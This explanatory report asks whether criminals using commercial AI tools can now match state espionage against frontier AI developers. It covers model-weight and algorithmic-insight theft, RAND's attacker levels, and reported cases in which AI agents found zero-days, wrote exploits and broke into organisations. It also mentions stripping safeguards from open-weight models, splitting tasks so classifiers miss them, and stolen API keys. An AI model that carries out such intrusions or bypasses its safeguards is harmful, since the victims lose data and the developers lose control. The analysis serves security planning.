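# Can ordinary attackers with AI tools match state espionage against frontier AI developers?

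## What AI developers guard and how attackers are ranked

Frontier developers, such as the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their trained models, and the unpublished methods used to make them, are worth stealing. Security planners have long assumed that only a few states could steal the best-guarded of these secrets. Commercial AI tools put that assumption in doubt, because anyone can now buy, rent or download AI models and agents (models that act by themselves over many steps). These tools can supply some of the skill and labour that a criminal lacks, though how much is disputed.

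AI developers choose their defences by deciding whom to keep out, and stopping a crime group costs far less than stopping an intelligence service. If AI tools let a crime group do what only states could do before, defences built to stop criminals will no longer stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic may be exposed to this problem. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the two companies' safeguards may work against criminals but could fall short against state-backed hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that to do better, the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their research.

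### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. For the largest models, they fill terabytes of storage. They are the subject of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. Many later writers on AI security have adopted the report's vocabulary. Nevo and colleagues chose weights because they are the combined product of a developer's data, methods and extensive computing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, which a thief would not have to spend. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND priced at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, which is the layout of the model before training, but the weights may reveal it.

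The owner also cannot refuse a thief's requests, watch for abuse or close an account once the weights are stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are built into the weights, so whoever has the file could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

RAND's follow-up to the report on weights, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Some concern training itself, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Others improve a model after its main training, or make the finished model run faster and answer better. The definition excludes weights, raw data and published knowledge. The value of such insights can be seen in language models, where better algorithms halved the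 computing needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

Weights and insights call for different thefts, and they reward different thieves. The comparison below draws on both RAND reports.

| | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Terabytes for a frontier model | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Where they are | On servers, ideally in few copies | In code, documents, messages, slides and people's heads |
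| How they leak | Someone copies a large file out of a guarded system, or finds a less guarded copy | Through stolen code and documents, but also through conversation, a glimpsed screen, a former employee or the model's visible behaviour |
| What the thief needs | Computing power to run the model | Computing power to train models, plus data and capable engineers |
| What the thief gains | One working model, at once | A method that can improve many later models |

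Model weights take longer to steal than algorithmic insights because the files are much larger. If a developer limits traffic out of its servers so that a hidden channel carries no more than one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to leave, which gives defenders time to notice. A two-page description of a training method takes a fraction of a second. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a scheme that also relies on the size of weights and aims to stretch their covert removal from minutes and hours to days and years. Such schemes do little to protect an algorithmic secret, which can be a couple of lines of code, according to Thiergart (2025) in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights. The experts whom RAND consulted on insights worried most about people talking.

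How useful a stolen secret is also depends on whether the thief can train models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. A crime group that trains no models would have to sell such a secret to benefit from it, most likely to a rival developer or a state. Weights are therefore a more natural target for an ordinary attacker, though they are also harder to steal.

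An attacker who takes over an employee's or partner's account can use an unreleased model without copying its weights, until someone notices. Such access may become more valuable. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the highest level of defence, that as AI comes close to automating AI research, frontier models will increasingly be worth more for the developer's own research than for sales to customers. Internal work may also contain sensitive discoveries. The US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

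Developers give the remaining asset, a model's outputs, to their customers. Anyone who collects enough outputs can train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Many models write out some of their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially useful for distillation because the second model can train on the steps as well as the result. Thiergart and colleagues therefore list outputs among the assets to protect, and RAND's 2024 report counts distillation among the ways to steal a model's capabilities.

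### RAND's scale

RAND ranks attackers by "operational capacity", in five levels from OC1 to OC5. The ranking applies to individual operations, so the same hacker group can appear at two levels. A capable group's operation counts as OC2 if it targets many victims broadly or gives the target low priority. Each definition describes the upper limit of its level, and the example in the last column is only a guide.

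| Level | People and time | Budget | Resources and prior access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | None | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target. Insiders have fewer resources but real access | A well-known criminal hacker group, or a disgruntled senior researcher |
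| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including human intelligence and physical operations, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | A leading state-sponsored hacker group on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

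OC4 operations are not rare. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 of them a year.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five kinds of attacker. SL1 consists of ordinary precautions such as multifactor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2 a developer applies industry best practice throughout, keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and brings in outside reviewers. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Few people may access the weights, they do so only through software that makes copying hard, and an intruder has to get through two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers. Attackers at this level may have many zero-days (flaws that a software maker does not know about and so has not fixed), so RAND does not rely on software alone at critical points and asks for hardware that limits how much data can leave. SL5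 requires eight layers and, except for models in production use, a completely isolated network. RAND judged SL5 unachievable in 2024 and accordingly makes a weaker claim for it. It says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, or most of them, but says only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the same five attacker categories but set separate security levels for insights. A developer might reasonably be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

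All of this rests on expert judgement. Nevo's team interviewed 32 people, including government security staff, industry specialists and senior employees of frontier developers. They compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. Experts rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then assigned a defence against a vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on that vector, and revised the levels in further rounds of consultation.

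The scores are expert judgements, which RAND describes as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, rather than measured probabilities. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Each score concerns a single operation by the most capable actor in the class against an average technology company with SL1 defences, as of 2024, so nobody can convert it into the odds that a particular developer will have its weights stolen next year.

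The experts largely agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but disagreed about OC4 and OC5, so the scale is weakest at the boundary that AI might shift. They also disagreed about defences for those upper levels, with some thinking the SL3 measures were enough against everyone and others thinking no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Secrecy explains part of the disagreement, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

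### What it would mean for AI to move an attacker up

More precisely, the question is whether AI moves an OC2 or OC3 attacker to OC4 or OC5, and whether it does so on every dimension or only some.

RAND combined people, time, money, skill and prior access into a single scale for simplicity. This works tolerably for human attackers, since intelligence services tend to have more of everything, but it already fits insiders less well. A disgruntled researcher is ranked at OC3 alongside a crime syndicate, despite having little money and no team, because of their access. AI could make an attacker's levels of these resources much more uneven. Ten people working for four months contribute just over three person-years of labour, compared with a hundred for an OC4 operation. Agents that work around the clock might plausibly fill a good part of that thirtyfold gap, and perhaps some of the gap in skill.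 It is much less clear how a rented model would give criminals legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or a spy who joined the company years ago.

RAND's scores give one measure of the gap between ordinary attackers and states. Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. AI would have to bring all eight within criminals' reach to close the gap fully, but fewer might be enough in practice if another way in stays open.

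Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack using RAND's attacker levels. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, and the team used language models in place of experts for the wider set. The AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but did not consistently favour low-ranking or high-ranking attackers. These are modelled estimates for older AI systems, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

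Their distinction between AI making each attack better and AI making attacks more numerous is more useful than their estimates. More attacks can matter even if no attacker rises in rank. If one attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts against a single company are rarely independent, because a defence that stops one will usually stop its near copies. Still, a developer that faces thousands of competent OC3 operations has a different problem from one that faces a dozen, and the OC level alone does not show the difference.

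### Three kinds of AI tool

An attacker's options depend heavily on which AI model the attacker can use. The debate often causes confusion by treating "AI" as a single thing, as this report has done so far.

Most people use frontier AI through products with safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. The company sells Fable 5 to the public at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Classifiers, programs that screen for risky requests, pass questions about subjects such as cyberattacks to an older, weaker model. Jacobs's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports that they also screen for distillation. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a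 single trick that defeats all the safeguards. That is the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't rule out narrower tricks. An attacker can also split a job into requests that each look harmless.

Mythos 5, the other form, lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted users such as security teams and infrastructure providers. The programme that gives them access covered roughly 200 organisations in June 2026, up from about 50, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI similarly restricts GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explained that this level means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive work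 such as reviewing code, but not for building exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fortune (2026) reported that full access went to a small group of testers that includes the US government.

Much of the alarming evidence about AI and hacking comes from models in this restricted form. According to Jacobs, users of an early Mythos version reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. Anthropic had approved these users, and they knew the systems they were testing, so the figure is much better evidence of what they can do with such a model than of what a criminal can do with a Fable 5 subscription.

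Open-weight models have no such gatekeeper. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them, run them in private and remove the safeguards. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 commentary on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, called that removal trivial and noted that nobody can recall a model after its release. DeepSeek itself said the model competed with the best American systems but was slightly behind them. An ordinary attacker can therefore choose between the strongest models on sale, whose use is monitored, and somewhat weaker ones that can be run unmonitored. An attacker can get the restricted models only if an approved user misuses or loses control of their access, or if someone steals the weights. The thief could then strip the safeguards from a model reserved for a few hundred organisations, and run or publish it.

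## The view that AI has closed the gap

Several companies that investigate hacking now argue that AI has removed most of what separated ordinary attackers from states. Anthropic makes the claim most plainly in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes misuse of its Claude models that its staff disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Its examples are a political activist, a loose group of criminals and a state spy, each of whom attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic concludes that criminals and states now differ mainly in intent.

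Sherrod DeGrippo of the security company Palo Alto Networks makes a similar claim. According to News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026), DeGrippo, who works in the company's Unit 42 research team, told a briefing that AI gives activist groups "the same tooling and sophistication as a state-sponsored group". She also worried about people with a grudge against a former employer. Such people are a particular concern for AI developers, whose former staff already know which secrets are valuable and roughly where they are.

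A developer that builds its defences to SL3 expects to stop a crime group of ten professionals. If Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks are right, AI now gives those ten people the labour, and much of the skill, of an OC4 operation. The group could then get through even if the defences meet SL3.

### The argument from attacker scarcity

*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, gives the reasoning behind the claim. It argues that most organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity" without saying so. Sophisticated attacks take rare expertise and a lot of time, so the few people capable of them choose their targets carefully. A software company with fifty employees is fairly safe from these attackers because they prefer more valuable targets. Large companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

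The argument runs as follows:

- Skilled labour has been the bottleneck in sophisticated attacks.
- AI supplies much of that labour cheaply.
- People without the skill, or without a team, can therefore run operations that used to require both.
- The sophistication of an attack therefore no longer reveals whether a state was behind it.

On this view, AI can close the gap by helping with only some of the many steps in an intrusion. Attackers without a specialist have got stuck on a few of them, such as finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A model that speeds up those steps makes the whole operation easier, even if a person directs everything else. Irregular therefore thinks that early tests, which asked whether a model could complete an entire intrusion, understated the change. It bases this view partly on an expert-level cryptography task of a kind that, until recently, marked the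 limit of what models could do.

Defenders can use the same models, but Irregular expects attackers to gain more from them. An attacker can concentrate on the weakest point, whereas the defender has to protect every point and investigate every alarm, including false ones. If attempts take so little effort that attackers can make many more of them, the people who read the alarms may be the first to be overwhelmed.

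The argument applies a little differently to a frontier developer than to a company with fifty employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are so well known that they were worth attacking even before attacks became cheaper. But AI could give more of the people who want to steal from them the ability to do it.

The last step, about who is behind an attack, can be right even if a large gap remains at the top of the scale. Investigators have treated sophistication as a sign of state backing for decades, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026), and Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. But states do not use their best people and methods on every job, and RAND ranks some of their operations at only OC2. A criminal who produces work of that quality will confuse an investigator, but may still be far less capable than the same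 state would be against a target it badly wanted.

### Three campaigns

Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 (GTG stands for "generative threat group") for several clusters of criminals it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. The criminals chose whom to attack and how to profit, and gave Claude general goals, such as using a stolen login or retrieving data from a range of targets. Claude then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran programs, summarised what it had found and repeated the process until the task was complete. Anthropic says that, very often, the criminals may not have understood the systems they were robbing.

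In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen access token (a developer's digital pass) to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through a company they trust. The affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. At an airline, the attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. However, they did not protect their own operations consistently. One operator exposed a server's address and several of the passwords and tokens the operation relied on, a mistake a good intelligence service would be expected to avoid.

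GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, two of them undergraduates at a university in Hunan. They set agents to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents analysed the software, proposed weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in the group's lab, and could keep working while the operators were away. One workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many were genuine, but it reports that the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product.

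The students and their colleagues built these workflows, read the results and took a direct part in some of the intrusions. They targeted about fifty organisations. They extracted student data from an education-technology company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency, and they got into a retailer's live systems. Another thirteen agents gathered public material on a schedule, including US military and government pages.

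Of the three campaigns, GTG-10007 matters most for RAND's scale, under which developers plan for attackers with a stock of zero-days only at SL4. If a few people with a commercial model can find new flaws at a rate close to a dozen a month, OC4 attackers are no longer the only ones who can have such a stock, and developers at SL3 have to plan for it too.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking hacktivist, someone who hacks for a political cause, who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The month-long campaign used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service, so other people paid for the AI and the activity appeared to be theirs. The hacktivist chose the targets and directed a team of agents that explored systems, reviewed code and checked findings from several AI models. In a single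 session, Claude helped write and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit worked on at least four sites.

Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14. The hacktivist stole somewhere between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and data on minors. About 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions, came from a single campaign-management platform. The hacktivist also built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and let anyone look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name.

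Of Anthropic's cases, this one best supports the view that AI has closed the gap, because the hacktivist had no team whose work could explain the results. The hacktivist was an OC2 attacker by number of people and length of time. The results look more like the work of an OC3 team, though not obviously like that of an OC4 team.

### Weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic says it chose these cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and that they are not typical. This matters little for a claim about what ordinary attackers can do, since one hacktivist who breaks into fourteen organisations is enough to show that a lone hacktivist can do so. The cases are much weaker evidence of how many such people exist. Anthropic also sees only the people who use its own models and get caught, so an attacker who runs an open-weight model in private would not appear in its report. The selection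 of cases could therefore exaggerate the trend or miss part of it.

Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and stories of dangerous misuse that it disrupted advertise both the model's power and the company's monitoring. But Anthropic also had to tell its customers that criminals had used Claude to get into an airline and that thieves had taken other customers' API keys. It further weakened its headline claim by conceding that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique and that the attackers mostly got in through familiar means such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summed up the cyber cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Neither that article nor CyberScoop's is independent confirmation, since both draw on Anthropic's account.

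A more damaging problem is that Anthropic never observed the attackers attempting the same job without AI. It therefore has no direct measure of uplift, which is what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it. Instead, it tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

The lack of a comparison weakens the ShinyHunters case most. Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters* traces the group's methods from stolen cloud storage to zero-days, and notes that it has outlasted arrests and the convictions of its founders. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that ShinyHunters used a zero-day in Oracle software to get into the FBI's employment site and took several terabytes of employee data. Hackaday mentions no use of AI in that attack, though there may have been some. A group with this record might well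 have turned one stolen token into control of a company's cloud systems without Claude, perhaps in a day instead of the three hours given in Anthropic's report. The three-hour figure is therefore probably the least informative one in the report about uplift.

The hacktivist's case is more convincing. One person probably couldn't have broken into fourteen organisations and built a large search platform within a few months without help. Anthropic's estimate that such work used to require a team is still a judgement, but it doesn't depend on knowing exactly how skilled the hacktivist was.

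It is also unclear whether GTG-10007 was an ordinary attacker. Anthropic calls the campaign an espionage operation and says the material its agents collected matched the priorities of state intelligence. One of the students had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. If a state client was paying, the case shows a state attacker using AI and isn't evidence about criminals.

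Some of Anthropic's findings suggest that the operators were not working for Chinese intelligence. Their hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, which would be an odd assignment from that country's own intelligence services. Anthropic also describes no resource that only a government could have given them, although official tolerance of hacking abroad would be valuable and would leave no trace. Even if a state did commission the work, undergraduates using a commercial model did part of it. That supports the claim about scarce skill but does not prove the claim about criminals.

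### Evidence from other investigators

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, published the most useful independent test. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who used at least two commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attackers left their plans, tools and notes on a server that anyone could read, so AWS could study their failures as well as their successes.

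AWS rated the attackers' own technical ability as low to medium, but they had so many AI-built custom tools that an investigator would normally have inferred a well-resourced development team. This partly answers the complaint about the missing comparison, because AWS could compare what the attackers did with evidence of what they could not do themselves. In several organisations, they took over the central directory of accounts and copied complete sets of login credentials.

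The notes also record repeated failures. The attackers got through the firewalls by finding login pages that were open to the internet and protected by weak passwords, and they largely failed at anything beyond the simplest routes. When a plan didn't fit what they found or an exploit failed, they couldn't fix it or think of another way in, and they left well-defended networks for easier ones. AWS's findings therefore confirm what Anthropic says about scale but contradict what it says about depth. A frontier developer should be defended well enough that these attackers would give up.

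Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit let an intruder skip the second step of a two-step login on a widely used administration tool. The intruder still needed a valid username and password, so the discovery is less alarming than the word "zero-day" suggests. Criminals had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by alerting the tool's maker. Google inferred with high confidence that AI was used, based on the style of the code, which included a severity score that a model seemed to have made up.

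A few months later, Google described a financially motivated attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker took thousands of credentials and worked at a speed and scale usually associated with larger groups. However, Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) notes that people were still involved in the attacks Google studied and that many of the AI techniques were at the trial stage.

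By October, agents were doing some of what the attackers in AWS's case could not. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100. The hacker's instructions came to fewer than 100 Chinese characters, according to Tom's Hardware's *A Chinese hacker used AI agents* (2026). In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a company's main application, so they searched its other systems and got in through an exposed control panel. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters, meaning it was beyond an amateur running other people's tools.

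Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με AI*, a Greek account of the same case, puts the cost of the campaign at about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. The total is half of RAND's budget for an OC2 attacker. The tools relied partly on DeepSeek and partly on Anthropic's Claude Code, so safeguards at a single company could not have prevented the campaign. Still, more than nine in ten attempts failed, and the affected companies that Newsbomb names reported no sign of a large loss of sensitive data. SharkNinja, a maker of kitchen appliances, said the hacker had reached only a product support site.

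The attackers, tools and targets all differed between February and October, so comparing the two months does not give a clean measure of progress. But AWS had said the reason the attackers it described did not get deep into their targets was that they could not change course, and the agents that Fagerland watched did change course, with almost no direction.

Other incidents are mostly further evidence of scale. Citing an investigation by Gambit Security, Ahmed (2026) reports in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* that the attackers also planted software on shopping sites to steal more cards. A criminal group called CyberCartel used agents running on Claude, Grok and a Chinese model against more than 400 Latin American institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. CyberCartel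 has been active since at least 2012, so here too it is hard to separate the uplift from AI from the group's experience. State groups benefit from the same public tools, according to LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies*.

### A break-in at OpenAI

None of these victims was a frontier developer. An airline or a political party may have weak defences for reasons that don't apply to OpenAI, so a successful attack on either is little evidence that OpenAI could be breached. The best reply to this objection is that in July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron used Claude to break into OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small security firm in India.

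Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the researchers got into the outside service that hosts OpenAI's discussion forum, and from there into an employee's ChatGPT account. That account let them read files in an internal code repository and suggest changes to it. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the newspaper that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets and is not thought to contain model weights. The researchers proposed one harmless change as proof and stopped. OpenAI said its review found only "limited reads" of code changes and descriptive data about private repositories.

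The whole operation took less than 72 hours, using a few days of an agent's time and a few hours of the researchers' own, according to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*. It was part of a two-month project against several large companies, for which AI use cost less than $3,000 in total. The researchers knew of only one company, Shopify, that had noticed them. With three people, two months and less than $3,000 of AI use, the project falls well within OC3 on RAND's measures of staff, time and money.

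Hacktron's work also comes close to providing the comparison missing from Anthropic's cases. The researchers first tried to write their exploit with Claude Opus 4.8 and failed over several sessions. Anthropic then released Opus 5, and the researchers had a working exploit with it by the next day. The people, the flaw and the target were the same, so the newer model probably made the difference. The researchers may have learned something from the failed sessions, and the test compares two models rather than work with and without AI, but it is much better evidence of uplift than a fast intrusion by an experienced group. Hacktron's founder reached the same conclusion as Irregular in a post that CoinGape's *OpenAI Hack* (2026) reproduces, writing that AI is reducing the scarce expertise needed to develop exploits and that "Work that once took months can now take days."

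The researchers had advantages that a typical criminal might lack. They find flaws for a living, and they directed the work throughout. Anthropic had also given them a special version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it offers to qualified security practitioners, whereas a criminal with an ordinary subscription might have met refusals. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic's Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* describes the exercise as an authorised assessment and notes that it does not show Claude could breach such a company independently.

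These qualifications limit what Hacktron shows about amateurs, but they are much less reassuring about OC3 attackers, who by definition include experienced professionals. A thief with the researchers' access could have searched the repository for a valuable method, but to take the weights they would have needed a way into a different and presumably better-guarded system. Hacktron's result therefore supports the claim that ordinary attackers can now threaten a frontier developer's algorithmic insights, but it doesn't directly support the same claim about weights.

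The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported in December that Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, had blocked an autonomous AI agent trying to obtain its cloud credentials. Related attacks reportedly obtained cloud credentials at two other companies.

### Stronger models

People who think AI has closed the gap also argue that the evidence is already out of date. Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the malicious cyber operations it reported. The affiliates, the students and the hacktivist all used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. If those were enough for a lone hacktivist to break into fourteen organisations, stronger models could plausibly help the same person do more, and Hacktron's experience shows how much a single new release can matter.

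Another, less worrying explanation for the absence of the strongest models is that attackers may have stayed with older ones because the strongest were no use to them. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce the strongest models' ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and Mythos is available only to approved users. If this explanation is right, a more capable restricted model would not help ordinary attackers much, at least while the restrictions remain effective.

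Those restrictions don't affect open-weight models. Once someone publishes an open-weight model that can write exploits as well as Opus 5 did for Hacktron, a criminal will no longer need a vetted account, a stolen API key or a way round the safeguards.

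## The view that states keep their advantage

People who doubt that AI has closed the gap between criminals and states argue that hacking is only part of what an intelligence service does. A model that writes better exploits makes a criminal a better hacker, but an intelligence service can also recruit an engineer, alter a server before the buyer receives it, or order a supplier to cooperate. Even if Anthropic is right that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools, states would still have these other methods.

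The draft SL5 standard indicates how much of the threat from states lies outside hacking. Thiergart and colleagues divide its defences into those for networks, buildings, computing hardware, staff and suppliers. They want developers to shield rooms so that nobody outside can pick up signals from the equipment, and to interview the references of people in the most sensitive jobs. Neither measure would make much sense against somebody who could only attack over the internet.

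The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about digital attacks. Their views varied far more on physical access, interception, supply chains and human spying, where states ought to have the largest lead. The case for a lasting state advantage is intuitive, but the expert evidence for it is therefore less settled than the evidence about ordinary hacking.

### What AI does to each advantage

Seven advantages matter most for stealing from an AI developer, and AI tools affect them very unequally.

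| What states have | What AI tools do to it | What an ordinary attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stored zero-days | Replace part of it | A large, tested stock, and early sight of flaws that other people find |
| Recruited or planted staff | Make it cheaper | Agents trained years ahead, and a government's power over people |
| Interception of communications | Replace a little of it | Taps on telephone networks and long-distance cables |
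| Tampering with supplies | Make it cheaper for software, leave it untouched for hardware | A hold over a manufacturer or a shipment |
| Physical access | Leave it almost untouched | Trained teams that can come and go unnoticed |
| Legal power over people and firms | Leave it untouched | Any such power |
| Patience without profit | Make waiting cheaper | Steady funding and safety from arrest |

Of the advantages states hold, AI has come closest to supplying zero-days. RAND treats finding a few and having many as different capabilities. An attacker with two can get past a couple of defences, but monitoring software may still catch the intrusion, whereas an attacker with fifty can probably defeat that software too. Intelligence services build up such stocks over years, and an earlier RAND study found that a typical flaw stayed unknown to outsiders for five years after an exploit developer discovered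 it. Some governments also benefit from other people's discoveries. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find a flaw to tell the state before the company whose product contains it.

Attackers could already buy individual zero-days before AI. RAND gives market prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million, so a crime group with an OC3 budget could afford some of them, but not dozens. The Changsha group's flaw-hunting agents suggest that small teams can now start building their own stock. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model went much further. In tests, it found thousands of serious flaws and developed working exploits 72.4 per cent of the time, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

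Criminals cannot buy Mythos, and the models they can run in private have been much weaker at this work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July. The testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes, whereas the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so a paying customer would not have got the same results.

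Better models may also make existing stocks of zero-days less valuable. If software makers use them to find and fix flaws, a zero-day that would once have lasted five years might last a few months. An intelligence service with a large stock would lose more than a criminal with none. The gap in zero-days could therefore shrink both because criminals find more of them and because states' stocks lose value, though nobody has measured how quickly.

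AI also makes it easier to plant someone inside a company. North Korea places workers in remote jobs at Western technology firms under false identities. They use AI to create these identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and do the work once hired, and some hold three or four jobs at once, according to CSIS. The tools are commercial, so a crime group could run a similar scheme.

A remote programmer hired under a false name would still be far from having access to the weights. The SL5 standard would require people in the most sensitive areas to pass the deepest vetting and work in pairs, and a convincing video call doesn't get around either requirement. Intelligence services have other ways to get an insider into those areas. They can train recruits long before choosing a target, because many employers look for the same qualities, and they can threaten an existing employee with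 prison to make them cooperate. Weaker attackers can also bribe and threaten people, but they can't jail anyone. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even the best private vetting is enough against an OC5 operation and suggest that developers may need a government's help.

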